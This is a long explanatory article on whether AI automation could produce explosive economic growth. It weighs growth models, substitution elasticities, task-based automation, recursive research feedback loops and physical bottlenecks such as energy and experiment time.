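Even someone who trusts no theory of growth knows that growth was steady over the last century, so their weights should reflect that rather than stay equal. Suppose a century like the last one was certain under steady growth, had a 54 per cent chance under rare jumps, and had a 20 per cent chance under smooth acceleration. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the matching chance and rescales the products to add up to 100 per cent. Equal starting weights then become about 57 per cent for steady growth, 31 per cent for rare jumps and 11 per cent for smooth acceleration, and the total falls from 20 to 9 per cent.

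The 20 per cent is a guess. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the model's median, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles. Such a long series of low results is unlikely under the model, unless the same cause kept them all low. The total would be 5 per cent if a steady century had only a 5 per cent chance under smooth acceleration, and 15 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance.

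The chance of explosive growth under smooth acceleration is also uncertain, because it depends on how much old data should count. Davidson's preferred version of the growth multiplier model gives an observation from 1940 about three-quarters of the weight of one from 2000. Cutting that to a half moves the median date to about 2130, and cutting it to about a fifth moves it well into the twenty-third century. He considered such steep discounts unreasonable for a long-range forecast, because the last 50 years would then outweigh everything else. If the three models are weighted equally, reducing the chance under smooth acceleration from 50 to 25 per cent lowers the overall chance from 20 to 12 per cent.

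Davidson's own estimate of the chance of explosive growth without advanced AI was 2 per cent. He kept it low because he trusted theories in which growth can't take off again without some replacement for a growing population, but he thought 5 to 10 per cent could also be reasonable. The mixture gives similar or higher figures because it leaves out those theories. It also takes no account of whether advanced AI will arrive, so its totals cover explosive growth from any cause.

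### The burden of proof

Davidson argued that people who want to rule out explosive growth "must positively reject any theory that implies it is plausible", which is hard to do from ignorance. This is right for people who put the probability close to zero, because the total probability can't be smaller than the contribution of any one theory. If smooth acceleration gives a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth, anyone who puts the total below 1 per cent must give smooth acceleration a weight below 2 per cent, which nearly amounts to rejecting it. But someone who thinks only that explosive growth is unlikely, with a total below 10 per cent, can give smooth acceleration a weight of almost 20 per cent and doesn't have to refute any theory.

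In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an estimate of catastrophic risk is extremely small, the chance that the calculation behind it is mistaken may be far larger. The same concern applies to the near-zero chance of explosive growth in the model by Müller and his co-authors, and to the 1 in 10^69 chance in Roodman's model that output never becomes infinite.

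Anyone who argues from ignorance that explosive growth is possible must accept that permanent stagnation and collapse are possible too. Few people can refute every theory in which growth stops for good, or in which war, disease or exhausted resources cause output to collapse. Growth theory supports stagnation better than steady growth, and Davidson considered slowing growth more likely than explosive growth. Collapse has happened on a large scale, as in the Americas after 1492, when most of the population died.

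Someone who trusts no theory of growth still can't give every outcome a large probability, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. If ten incompatible outcomes each got 10 per cent because nobody had refuted them, nothing would be left for ordinary growth. Sharing the probability equally doesn't solve the problem either, because the shares depend on how one divides up the possible outcomes. Explosive growth gets a half if the only alternative is "no explosive growth", but a fifth if the list is collapse, stagnation, steady growth, moderately faster growth and explosive growth. Philosophers have long made this objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should count as equally likely when nothing favours one over another.

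A theory therefore needs evidence in its favour, not just the lack of a refutation, before it deserves much weight. There is some evidence for explosive growth, because growth rates have risen greatly before. But giving it a large share of the weight requires believing that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and the frontier economies have grown at least tenfold since 1900 without a lasting rise in their growth rate.

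## What growth models predict if machines can replace workers

The semi-endogenous growth model implies that economic growth will slow as population growth slows. The same model gives a very different forecast if machines can do people's work, because an economy can build machines much faster than its population can grow. Davidson took models designed to explain modern growth and changed only the assumption about how well capital can replace labour. Many then predicted explosive growth, though each required particular conditions.

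### An economy of machines

In the simplest case, machines do all the work and nobody improves them. Output then depends only on the amount of capital:

output = A × K

K is the value of all machines, buildings and equipment, and A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. People save a share s of output and spend it on more capital, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out. Capital and output therefore both grow at the same rate:

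growth rate = s × A − δ

In today's rich economies, capital is worth roughly three years of output, so A is about one third. If people save 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3 per cent a year.

In the usual model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to use them all. If machines can replace workers, each new machine adds as much as the last, so growth can continue at 3 per cent, close to today's GWP growth, without a growing population or better technology.

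To reach 30 per cent growth, s × A would have to be 0.35. With saving at 25 per cent, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.4 units of output a year, about four times as much as today. Higher saving alone would not be enough, because growth would be only 28 per cent even if people saved everything. Full automation therefore does not produce explosive growth if machines produce no more per dollar than today's capital does.

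### The price of a machine worker

New machine workers might be much cheaper than the capital that an economy uses today. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu examine this case with a model that keeps labour separate from other capital. Labour counts for 70 per cent of production and capital for 30 per cent. Savings can buy either AI workers or ordinary equipment, and technology never improves. They find that long-run growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

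cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With saving at 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the hardware to match one brain actually costs almost the same, if AI software can be as efficient as the brain. They use an estimate of about 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, or 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar of computer hardware provides about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, so matching one brain takes about $15,000 of hardware.

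This result differs from the simple case, where full automation left growth at 3 per cent, because each dollar of capital produces more output here. If people save 20 per cent of their income, growth of 30 per cent requires each dollar of capital to produce at least $1.50 of output a year, compared with about 33 cents today.

Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital at about $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or $424,000 of capital per worker. In their model, AI workers cost $15,000 each, and the extra output comes from firms responding to that low price by using far more workers. Growth is fastest when 70 per cent of investment goes to AI workers, which leaves each of them with only about $6,400 of other capital. If each AI worker instead needed $424,000 of other capital, a dollar of capital would produce about as much as it does now and growth would stay ordinary.

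The forecast therefore assumes that an economy with less than one-sixtieth as much equipment per worker would still gain a lot from each extra worker. That might be realistic for writing software, which needs little equipment beyond the computer itself, but it is harder to believe for steelmaking or transport.

The result is also sensitive to cost. In the model, growth before depreciation falls by a factor of five when the cost of a machine worker rises tenfold:

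| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year with 20 per cent saving, before depreciation |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150 per cent |
| $15,000 | 30 per cent |
| $150,000 | 6 per cent |

The $15,000 cost could well be off by a factor of ten, because nobody knows how much computation future AI will need to do a person's job, and the figure doesn't include a robot body. Slow investment matters less. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and having the extra workers reduce growth only slightly.

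### When machines also do research

In the models so far, machines only produce goods and services. If they also do research, extra output can fund more machine researchers, which can restart the ideas feedback loop. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much of the production and research machines do, and on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

A model based on a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gives a condition for this. Suppose the number of people stays constant and:

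output = A^η × K^α × (workers)^(1−α)

increase in A per year is proportional to A^φ × K^β × (researchers)^(1−β)

Here A means technology again, and the other symbols are:

- α is the share of production that capital accounts for, measured by its share of income.
- β is the same share for research, with people accounting for the rest.
- η is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. It is 1 if TFP measures technology.
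- φ is the returns to research, as before. The lower it is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by η per cent. Part of the extra output buys more capital, which raises output again, and capital eventually grows by η/(1−α) per cent. In research, each extra per cent of capital eventually improves technology by β/(1−φ) per cent. As in Kremer's model, growth accelerates when the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, which means:

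ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ for the whole United States economy rounds to −2, so the right-hand side is 3. If capital's share is 0.4 in both production and research and η is 1, the left-hand side is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which is much too low.

| Capital's share in production (α) | Capital's share in research (β) | β/(1−α) | Does growth accelerate if φ = −2? | Does growth accelerate if φ = 0? |
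|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | No | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | Only just fails | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

With φ at −2, growth wouldn't accelerate even if machines did all research, as long as people remained as important in production as they are today. Growth would accelerate if machines took over 90 per cent of production, even with no further automation of research. Automating production has the larger effect because machines that make more machines increase the capital available for every other use, including research.

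Erdil and Besiroglu obtain a similar condition by assuming that output can buy research directly, which amounts to setting β at 1. Using Bloom and colleagues' ratio of 0.32, they find that growth accelerates if capital, which now includes machine workers, has a share in production above 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs could thus account for almost a third of production without stopping the acceleration. Kremer's model gave the same condition for human populations, with people in place of machines.

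These conditions already allow for research getting harder, a point Davidson made in reply to people who think diminishing returns rule out explosive growth. Each new idea may need more researchers than the last, but if the number of machine researchers rises fast enough, technology can still improve at a faster rate.

### How long the acceleration takes

An economy can meet the condition and still take a long time to reach 30 per cent growth. As an illustration, take the machine economy described above, with output growing at about 3 per cent, and suppose that technology initially improves by 1.4 per cent a year. Growth reaches 30 per cent when technology has become 4.2 times as productive. With φ at −2, the time this takes depends on who does the research:

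| Who does the research | Years for growth to rise from 3 to 30 per cent |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | About 1,700 |
| People, with research effort growing 4.3 per cent a year | About 100 |
| Machines whose number grows with the economy | About 60 |
| The same, after a tenfold jump in research effort at the start | About 25 |

With a fixed number of people, technological progress slows rapidly, because each doubling of technology makes the next 1 per cent improvement eight times as hard. In the second row, research effort keeps growing as it did in the United States between the 1930s and the 2000s. Machine researchers shorten the wait to about 60 years, mostly because their number grows faster as economic growth speeds up.

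In these rough calculations, the timing of explosive growth depends heavily on how much research effort increases when automation begins. Explosive growth could follow within a few decades if AI researchers are cheap enough for research effort to jump tenfold at once, but if automation only replaces existing researchers one for one, growth would not reach 30 per cent until the 2080s, even if the change happened today.

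Growth could also exceed 30 per cent a year for a time without any feedback loop. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that automating much of the economy quickly would cause a large one-off increase in output. If automation made output ten times as large over eight years, growth would average 33 per cent a year. Spread over 30 years, the same increase would add only about 8 per cent a year. An eight-year surge would meet their definition of explosive growth but would be too short to count towards Davidson's probabilities.

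### How easily machines must replace people

These results can hold even if machines do some things worse than people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, σ is 2, and if they use 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5.

A common formula for production with capital K and labour L is:

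output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows output when one unit of labour works with more and more capital.

| Capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much capital is added, because the economy runs out of workers. When σ is 1, output keeps rising, but the amount each extra unit of capital adds falls toward zero. When σ is 2, that amount also falls at first, but it levels off at a quarter of a unit of output as the economy becomes more like one in which machines do all the work.

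An elasticity above 1 is a weaker requirement than perfect substitution. According to Davidson, it means that some amount of capital, perhaps very large, can completely replace any worker. In the σ = 2 example, four units of capital with no workers produce as much as one unit of capital and one worker. If σ is 1 or less, an economy without workers produces nothing.

The prediction depends on where the elasticity is above 1. If it is above 1 only in production, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent as capital accumulates. Growth can then rise without limit as technology improves, but technology may improve slowly because people still do some of the research. The economy also has to save enough to replace capital that wears out. Otherwise capital stops growing before machines have taken over most of the work.

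If the elasticity is above 1 only in research, research effort can eventually grow as fast as capital, but the shortage of workers still limits output. With capital's share in production at 0.4, growth accelerates only if φ is above −0.67. If φ is about −2, the economy-wide estimate, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

If the elasticity is above 1 in both production and research, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent in each, and the left side of the condition grows without limit. In this model, growth then eventually accelerates for any value of φ, as long as capital keeps accumulating, though a very low φ can delay the acceleration for a long time.

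Labour's share of income would change as well as the growth rate. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that growth in output per person and labour's share of income have long been fairly stable in industrial countries, and that AI could end either or both patterns. In the models with an elasticity above 1, labour's share can fall towards zero well before growth becomes explosive.

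Partial automation has a more limited effect. If TFP keeps growing at 1.4 per cent a year, population is constant and nothing else changes, long-run growth is 1.4/(1−α) per cent, where α is capital's share of income. That is 2.3 per cent when the share is 0.4, and 14 per cent when it is 0.9. To reach 30 per cent, the share would have to exceed 0.95, and growth would take many decades to approach its long-run rate.

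Even these figures may be too high if some essential tasks are hard to automate. Davidson noted that in the model by Aghion and his co-authors, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. A lasting increase requires either continually automating new tasks or automating all of them, so the remaining bottleneck tasks can matter more than those already automated.

### Rising growth without infinite output

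Some of these models imply that output becomes infinite at a particular date, while in others growth rises without limit but output is always finite. In the earlier example, the machine economy starts with growth of about 3 per cent. If its technology improves at a constant 1.4 per cent a year, growth reaches 30 per cent after about a century and 66 per cent after about 150 years, and keeps rising without limit, but output is finite in every year. If machines do the research, growth reaches 30 per cent after about 60 years, and output becomes infinite about a dozen years later.

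Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of AI progress have often treated these two kinds of growth as one. He studies AI capability, not economic output, but much of the mathematics applies to both. Economists usually assume a power law, like the one behind Roodman's curve, under which any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

Other formulas don't have this property. Ord's example is:

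increase in A per year = A × log(A)

Here the growth rate rises by the same amount each time A doubles. A grows faster than any exponential curve but never becomes infinite, as in Lee's population model. Ord suggests that this could describe a team of AI researchers that grows in proportion to A, if each researcher also benefits slightly from having more colleagues. He grants that this case is narrow in continuous models, because a small change in the formula can produce slower growth or an infinite result.

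Ord's stronger argument is about what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. An AI system has to design its successor, then someone has to train and test that successor before it can begin the next round. The usual equations leave out this delay, so each improvement starts to help with the next one immediately.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total can't be infinite, however quickly the additions grow. The total can become infinite only if rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited period.

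Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. But if factories need three months to make new chips, no doubling can take less time than that. The fourth doubling reaches this limit, and after that computers become 16 times as fast each year, which is extremely rapid growth but at a constant rate.

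Ord therefore expects a possible intelligence explosion to have several phases. Progress starts at the speed of human research and accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles at a fast but constant percentage rate if each round improves AI by the same percentage. If each round instead adds only a fixed amount, progress becomes linear and its percentage rate falls. Progress eventually slows as the technology approaches its limits.

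The same reasoning suggests that an economy of machines could accelerate and then settle at a constant growth rate, because factories, power stations and mines take time to build. If each round of reinvestment enlarges the economy by 50 per cent and takes at least 18 months, growth can't exceed about 31 per cent a year. If each round takes at least three years instead, the limit is about 14 per cent. A minimum time per round therefore rules out infinite output, but whether growth could still be explosive depends on how long each round takes and how much it adds.

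Ord warns that a short record can't show which kind of growth is under way. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the monthly growth rate kept rising by the same amount, capability would never reach infinity, though the early figures might suggest it would. The curves fitted to the history of world output have the same limitation.

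### Simulations with gradual automation

Economists have also modelled the period in which machines gradually take over more jobs. In an early example, published by Hanson in 2001, computers are at first expensive and do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. As they become cheaper, they take over most jobs. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, growth in his model rises from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40 per cent.

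Hanson's result depends mainly on the assumption that computers keep getting cheaper rapidly. Cheaper computers have little effect on total output while people do most of the work, but once computers do most of it, their rate of improvement largely determines how fast the economy grows. The model doesn't explain why hardware would keep improving at that rate, so we can't use it to judge whether the improvement would last long enough for growth to reach 40 per cent.

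In a 2024 paper, Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh focus on the pace of automation. They divide human work into tasks of different complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. In some scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years, or even five. In others, people always have more complex tasks to do. Once machines can do everything, output depends on capital alone, as in the simple machine economy. Wages can fall before then if automation makes workers redundant faster than the economy adds capital for them to use.

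GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, combines automation with decisions about how much to invest. Investors pay for computing power and better software, which allow AI to do more tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for further investment. The model includes costs of expanding capital quickly, so investors can't turn all their money into working data centres at once. Users can change the assumptions, including how much computing power full automation needs, and see how growth responds. The scenarios with explosive growth depend on these assumptions.

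*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments, and better software can help design chips. The economy provides another feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

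One paper runs a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that fully automates software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model's output becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, where automating all research didn't accelerate growth if φ was −2. But that calculation assumed that the number of machine researchers grows only when the economy buys more capital. Better AI software can also increase the amount of research that existing computers do. If researchers make an AI system twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it. With a fixed amount of computing power, progress then accelerates if:

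λ > 1 − φ

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the condition fails, since 1 is less than 3. So this loop can cause an explosion by itself only if software ideas get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in the economy as a whole. The other loops can help make up a shortfall.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for combining such loops. It measures each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. Progress accelerates without further outside help if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

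For example, suppose existing software has no direct effect on how easily people find improvements, so φ is 0. If 1 per cent better software makes AI 1 per cent more capable, and this speeds up research by 0.8 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.8 and progress slows over time. If higher output also pays for more computing power, adding a loop with a strength of 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, though neither loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

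The rule also shows a gap in a famous argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that machines might do all the research and still make slower progress each year if new ideas become harder to find too quickly. They roughly estimate that the AI loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

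The six-year result in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues may also be a poor forecast of GWP. An infinite result suggests that the model leaves something out, such as the minimum time that each round of research takes. Better software might help mainly with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI that becomes very good at improving AI and AI that becomes better at economically valuable work in general. Rapid gains in the first ability could raise world output much less than rapid gains in the second.

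### Reinvestment and the limits of the theory

All these forecasts require people to spend enough of the extra output on more machines or research. If each unit of capital produced 1.4 units of output a year, saving 25 per cent of output would give 30 per cent growth, while saving 10 per cent would give only 9 per cent. Most of the models use a saving rate based on past behaviour. People who expected to be far richer in a few years might save less, because they would have less reason to go without now. But automation could also raise the return on saving and shift income to wealthy people, who already save a large share of it. Erdil and Besiroglu mention effects in both directions, and the theory doesn't show which would be larger.

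A low saving rate would be less of an obstacle to fast growth if machines became very productive, because even a small share of output would then buy many more machines. Fast growth also would not require people to hold down their consumption permanently, because consumption grows as fast as output when the saving rate is constant.

Growth theory therefore implies that if machines can replace people in most production and research, and people reinvest enough of the output, the growth rate should rise, even if ideas become harder to find as quickly as they have in the United States. Explosive growth also requires machines that are cheap or productive enough, and feedback that works quickly enough. Anyone who accepts the semi-endogenous explanation of the last century's growth has reason to take the explosive growth story seriously, because the standard and explosive forecasts come from the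 same equations with different assumptions about labour.

Economists who think institutions matter more than the number of researchers have less reason to accept the claim. An economy with billions of machine workers might still grow slowly if its laws and organisations kept firms from using them well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* treats this as a reason for less confidence, but not as a decisive objection. It also acknowledges that forecasts of explosive growth apply economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The estimate of φ, for instance, comes from research done by people, with human lifespans, specialisations and habits of sharing results. A large population of machine researchers, many of them copies of one another, might duplicate more work than people do, or might find ideas that people would have missed.

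## What could hold growth below 30 per cent

In growth theory, forecasts of explosive growth depend on machines replacing people in most production and research. If people still do a few essential tasks, or if an essential input can't grow quickly, those tasks or that input may be the main limit on output, however productive machines become elsewhere. Some of these limits would cap the size of the economy but still allow a decade of very fast growth, so it matters how quickly the economy would reach them.

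### The task model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy that produces output by completing a fixed range of tasks. People do some and machines do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. A restaurant with free ingredients, for example, still can't serve many more meals without more cooks.

If all tasks are equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, the model has a simple form:

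1 ÷ output = the average, over all tasks, of 1 ÷ (amount of that task done)

Suppose the economy starts with one unit of every task, so output is 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and do an unlimited amount of each. For those tasks, 1 divided by the amount falls to zero, while for the others it stays at 1. The average is one half, and output is 1 divided by that average, or 2. If machines take over 90 per cent of the tasks, the average is one tenth, so output can't rise above 10 however good the machines are.

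These limits assume that displaced workers stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each of the others, and output doubles again to 4. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour and the limit rises to 100.

| Tasks automated | Displaced workers | Limit on output | Extra growth a year if the gain takes 10 years | If it takes 50 years |
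|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Stop working | 2 times | 7 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Half | Move to other tasks | 4 times | 15 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Stop working | 10 times | 26 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Move to other tasks | 100 times | 58 per cent | 9.6 per cent |

A tenfold gain over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year, would bring total growth to almost exactly 30 per cent a year. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

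Unlimited machine output is an extreme assumption. If machines did only ten times as much of each automated task and displaced workers stopped working, automating 90 per cent of tasks would raise output 5.3 times instead of ten. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers in 2023. Getting near the limits in the table would therefore require building much more hardware.

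### Why a century of automation left growth steady

In a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so automating more tasks raises both capital's share of income and the long-run growth rate. But as machines took over farming, weaving and bookkeeping, American growth stayed near 2 per cent and capital's share changed little.

With an elasticity below 1, automation has two opposing effects on capital's share. Machines do more tasks, which raises the share. But their output also becomes cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price, which lowers the share. Meanwhile, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

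In the example above, halving the number of tasks that people do allows output to quadruple. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the halving takes about 70 years. Quadrupling output in that time means growth of 2 per cent a year. The next halving takes another 70 years, so growth stays at 2 per cent even as the economy approaches full automation. When Aghion and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, capital's share of income settled at about a third.

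This version of the model can explain the modern record only if automation is the sole form of progress. If the machines also improve, either growth or capital's share tends to rise. Aghion and his co-authors roughly reproduced recent American data by alternating 30-year periods of automation with 30-year pauses, in a simulation they call highly stylised. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain the steadiness differently, suggesting that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as machines take over old ones.

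### How low is the elasticity?

Benjamin Jones, an economist who helped develop the task model, reviewed Davidson's study and thought growth of 30 per cent very unlikely. He calculated that income per person would rise by only 50 per cent if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Davidson replied that output would quadruple. They used the same model with different elasticities. Davidson's was two thirds, and Jones's result implies one of about 0.37.

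| Elasticity between tasks | Half automated, workers stop | Half automated, workers move | 90 per cent automated, workers stop | 90 per cent automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly, but economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. They consider values below about a third, which would block very large gains, implausible. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that estimates for capital and labour set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms that buy more machines can also give them new tasks.

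The share of American business income that goes to computers is evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below 1. It rose to 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3 per cent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising.

The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on whether displaced workers move to other tasks. If they do, automating 90 per cent of tasks allows a 27-fold gain even with an elasticity of 0.3, and achieving that within ten years would take growth of 39 per cent a year. A low elasticity therefore rules out explosive growth only if automation is also slow or workers can't move.

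### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how fast automation has been. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate the share machines did in each decade. Across private business, the share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over just under 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

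They combined these figures with official productivity data and found that machines had improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later TFP growth. On this account, most growth came from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

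The measurement is sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation happened. If automation was half as fast, the lower limit on the gap falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call this part of the work "heroic" and mark the draft as preliminary.

They then built a model in which machines also take over research tasks, so automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate they have in private business. In the other, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry.

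| | Private business pace | Computer industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machine and human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Later growth | 2.5 per cent by 2075 | 9.6 per cent by 2040 |
| Eventual result if machines can take over nearly every task | 19 per cent a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

At the slower pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent, the assumed rate at which people improve. But at the slower pace, the forecasts with and without such tasks are almost identical for the next 75 years, so decades of data might not show which forecast is right.

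The faster version produces explosive growth within about 35 years, unless some essential tasks always need people. Its starting growth rate of 4.2 per cent is about twice the actual rate, because it assumes that the whole economy is improving as fast as the computer industry.

The two versions differ in the strength of the loop between ideas and automation, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

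strength = (0.5 + x/(1−σ)) ÷ 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity between tasks, 0.5 is the annual improvement in people's own productivity and 3 is the economy's current growth rate. When x is 1.7 and σ is 0.3, the strength is close to 1, the level above which growth explodes. Raising x to 4 increases the strength to about 2.

An economy this close to the threshold is very sensitive to small changes. Jones and Tonetti's detailed estimate of the strength for private business is 0.95, which gives eventual growth of 19 per cent a year with 1 per cent population growth. A strength of 0.90 would give 9 per cent, and 0.97 would give 32 per cent. Raising the elasticity in the formula from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a strength of 1.3, which is enough for an explosion.

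With an elasticity of 0.3, the same term, x/(1−σ), implies that each 1 per cent of remaining tasks that machines take over adds about 1.4 per cent to what the workforce can produce. Growth of 30 per cent would therefore require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. That is about ten times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured for private business and five times the rate for computers.

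The projections have changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes an early version in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and any explosion might become visible only after 2100. Growth in the computer-industry case reached 9.6 per cent in the March draft and 13 per cent in Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 Stanford talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

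Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply, accepts most of the model but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030. People would then no longer be the weak links, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter. Energy or some other input might limit growth instead.

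The evidence for that date is much weaker for physical work than for office work. The blogger relies mainly on AI's progress at cognitive tests and assumes that physical skills will follow. Jones and Tonetti think some tasks, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building, will need people for at least several decades. If robots take over such work quickly, the history of automation since 1950 will be a poor guide to its future speed.

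### Harder research

Fully automating research would not make undiscovered ideas easier to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and say that AI may be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". AI might still overcome one cause of slower research, the growing time people need to learn what others have already discovered.

If ideas get harder to find as quickly as is usually estimated, growth can still accelerate as long as inputs that can be accumulated account for more than 68 per cent of production. If returns to research were about a third as large, that share would have to exceed about 90 per cent. A much steeper fall in returns than estimated would therefore be a serious obstacle, though cheap enough machine workers could produce explosive growth for a time without new ideas.

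Rapid research might also weaken the incentive to do it. In an appendix, Aghion and his co-authors consider inventions that need a machine step and then a human one. If each invention almost immediately replaces the last, inventors have no time to profit, so firms stop paying for the human step and growth slows. This problem arises only if research still needs people and relies on private profits for funding.

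### Energy and land

Some inputs are limited by nature. Power stations can't exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, and the area of land is fixed. The task model gives a rough idea of how much such an input could matter. Suppose energy accounts for 5 per cent of spending, its supply never increases and every other input becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could still rise 20-fold, which is 35 per cent a year if spread over ten years. With an elasticity of 0.3, it could rise only 3.6-fold, or 14 per cent a year over the same period.

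Energy supply can increase, since the world uses about 20 terawatts and the sunlight reaching the earth carries several thousand times as much. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 34 years, and waste heat would become a serious problem much earlier. Natural limits therefore rule out a century of 30 per cent growth, unless the economy needs far less energy per unit of output, but they don't rule out a decade of it. Over a decade, the main constraint is how quickly people can build power stations, grids and mines.

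*Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly criticises arguments from physical limits because they rarely include a calculation of how much growth the limits would allow. But it rejects high confidence in explosive growth, partly because of uncertainty about land, energy and other inputs that are slow to increase.

### Experiments, construction and adjustment

In his review, Benjamin Jones argued that thinking faster isn't enough for science, because many theories can fit the same facts and only new observations can show which is right. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for it to be built, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took about ten years to build. If every important advance needed an experiment that took that long to prepare, each would have to make the economy about 14 times as large to keep growth at 30 per cent a year.

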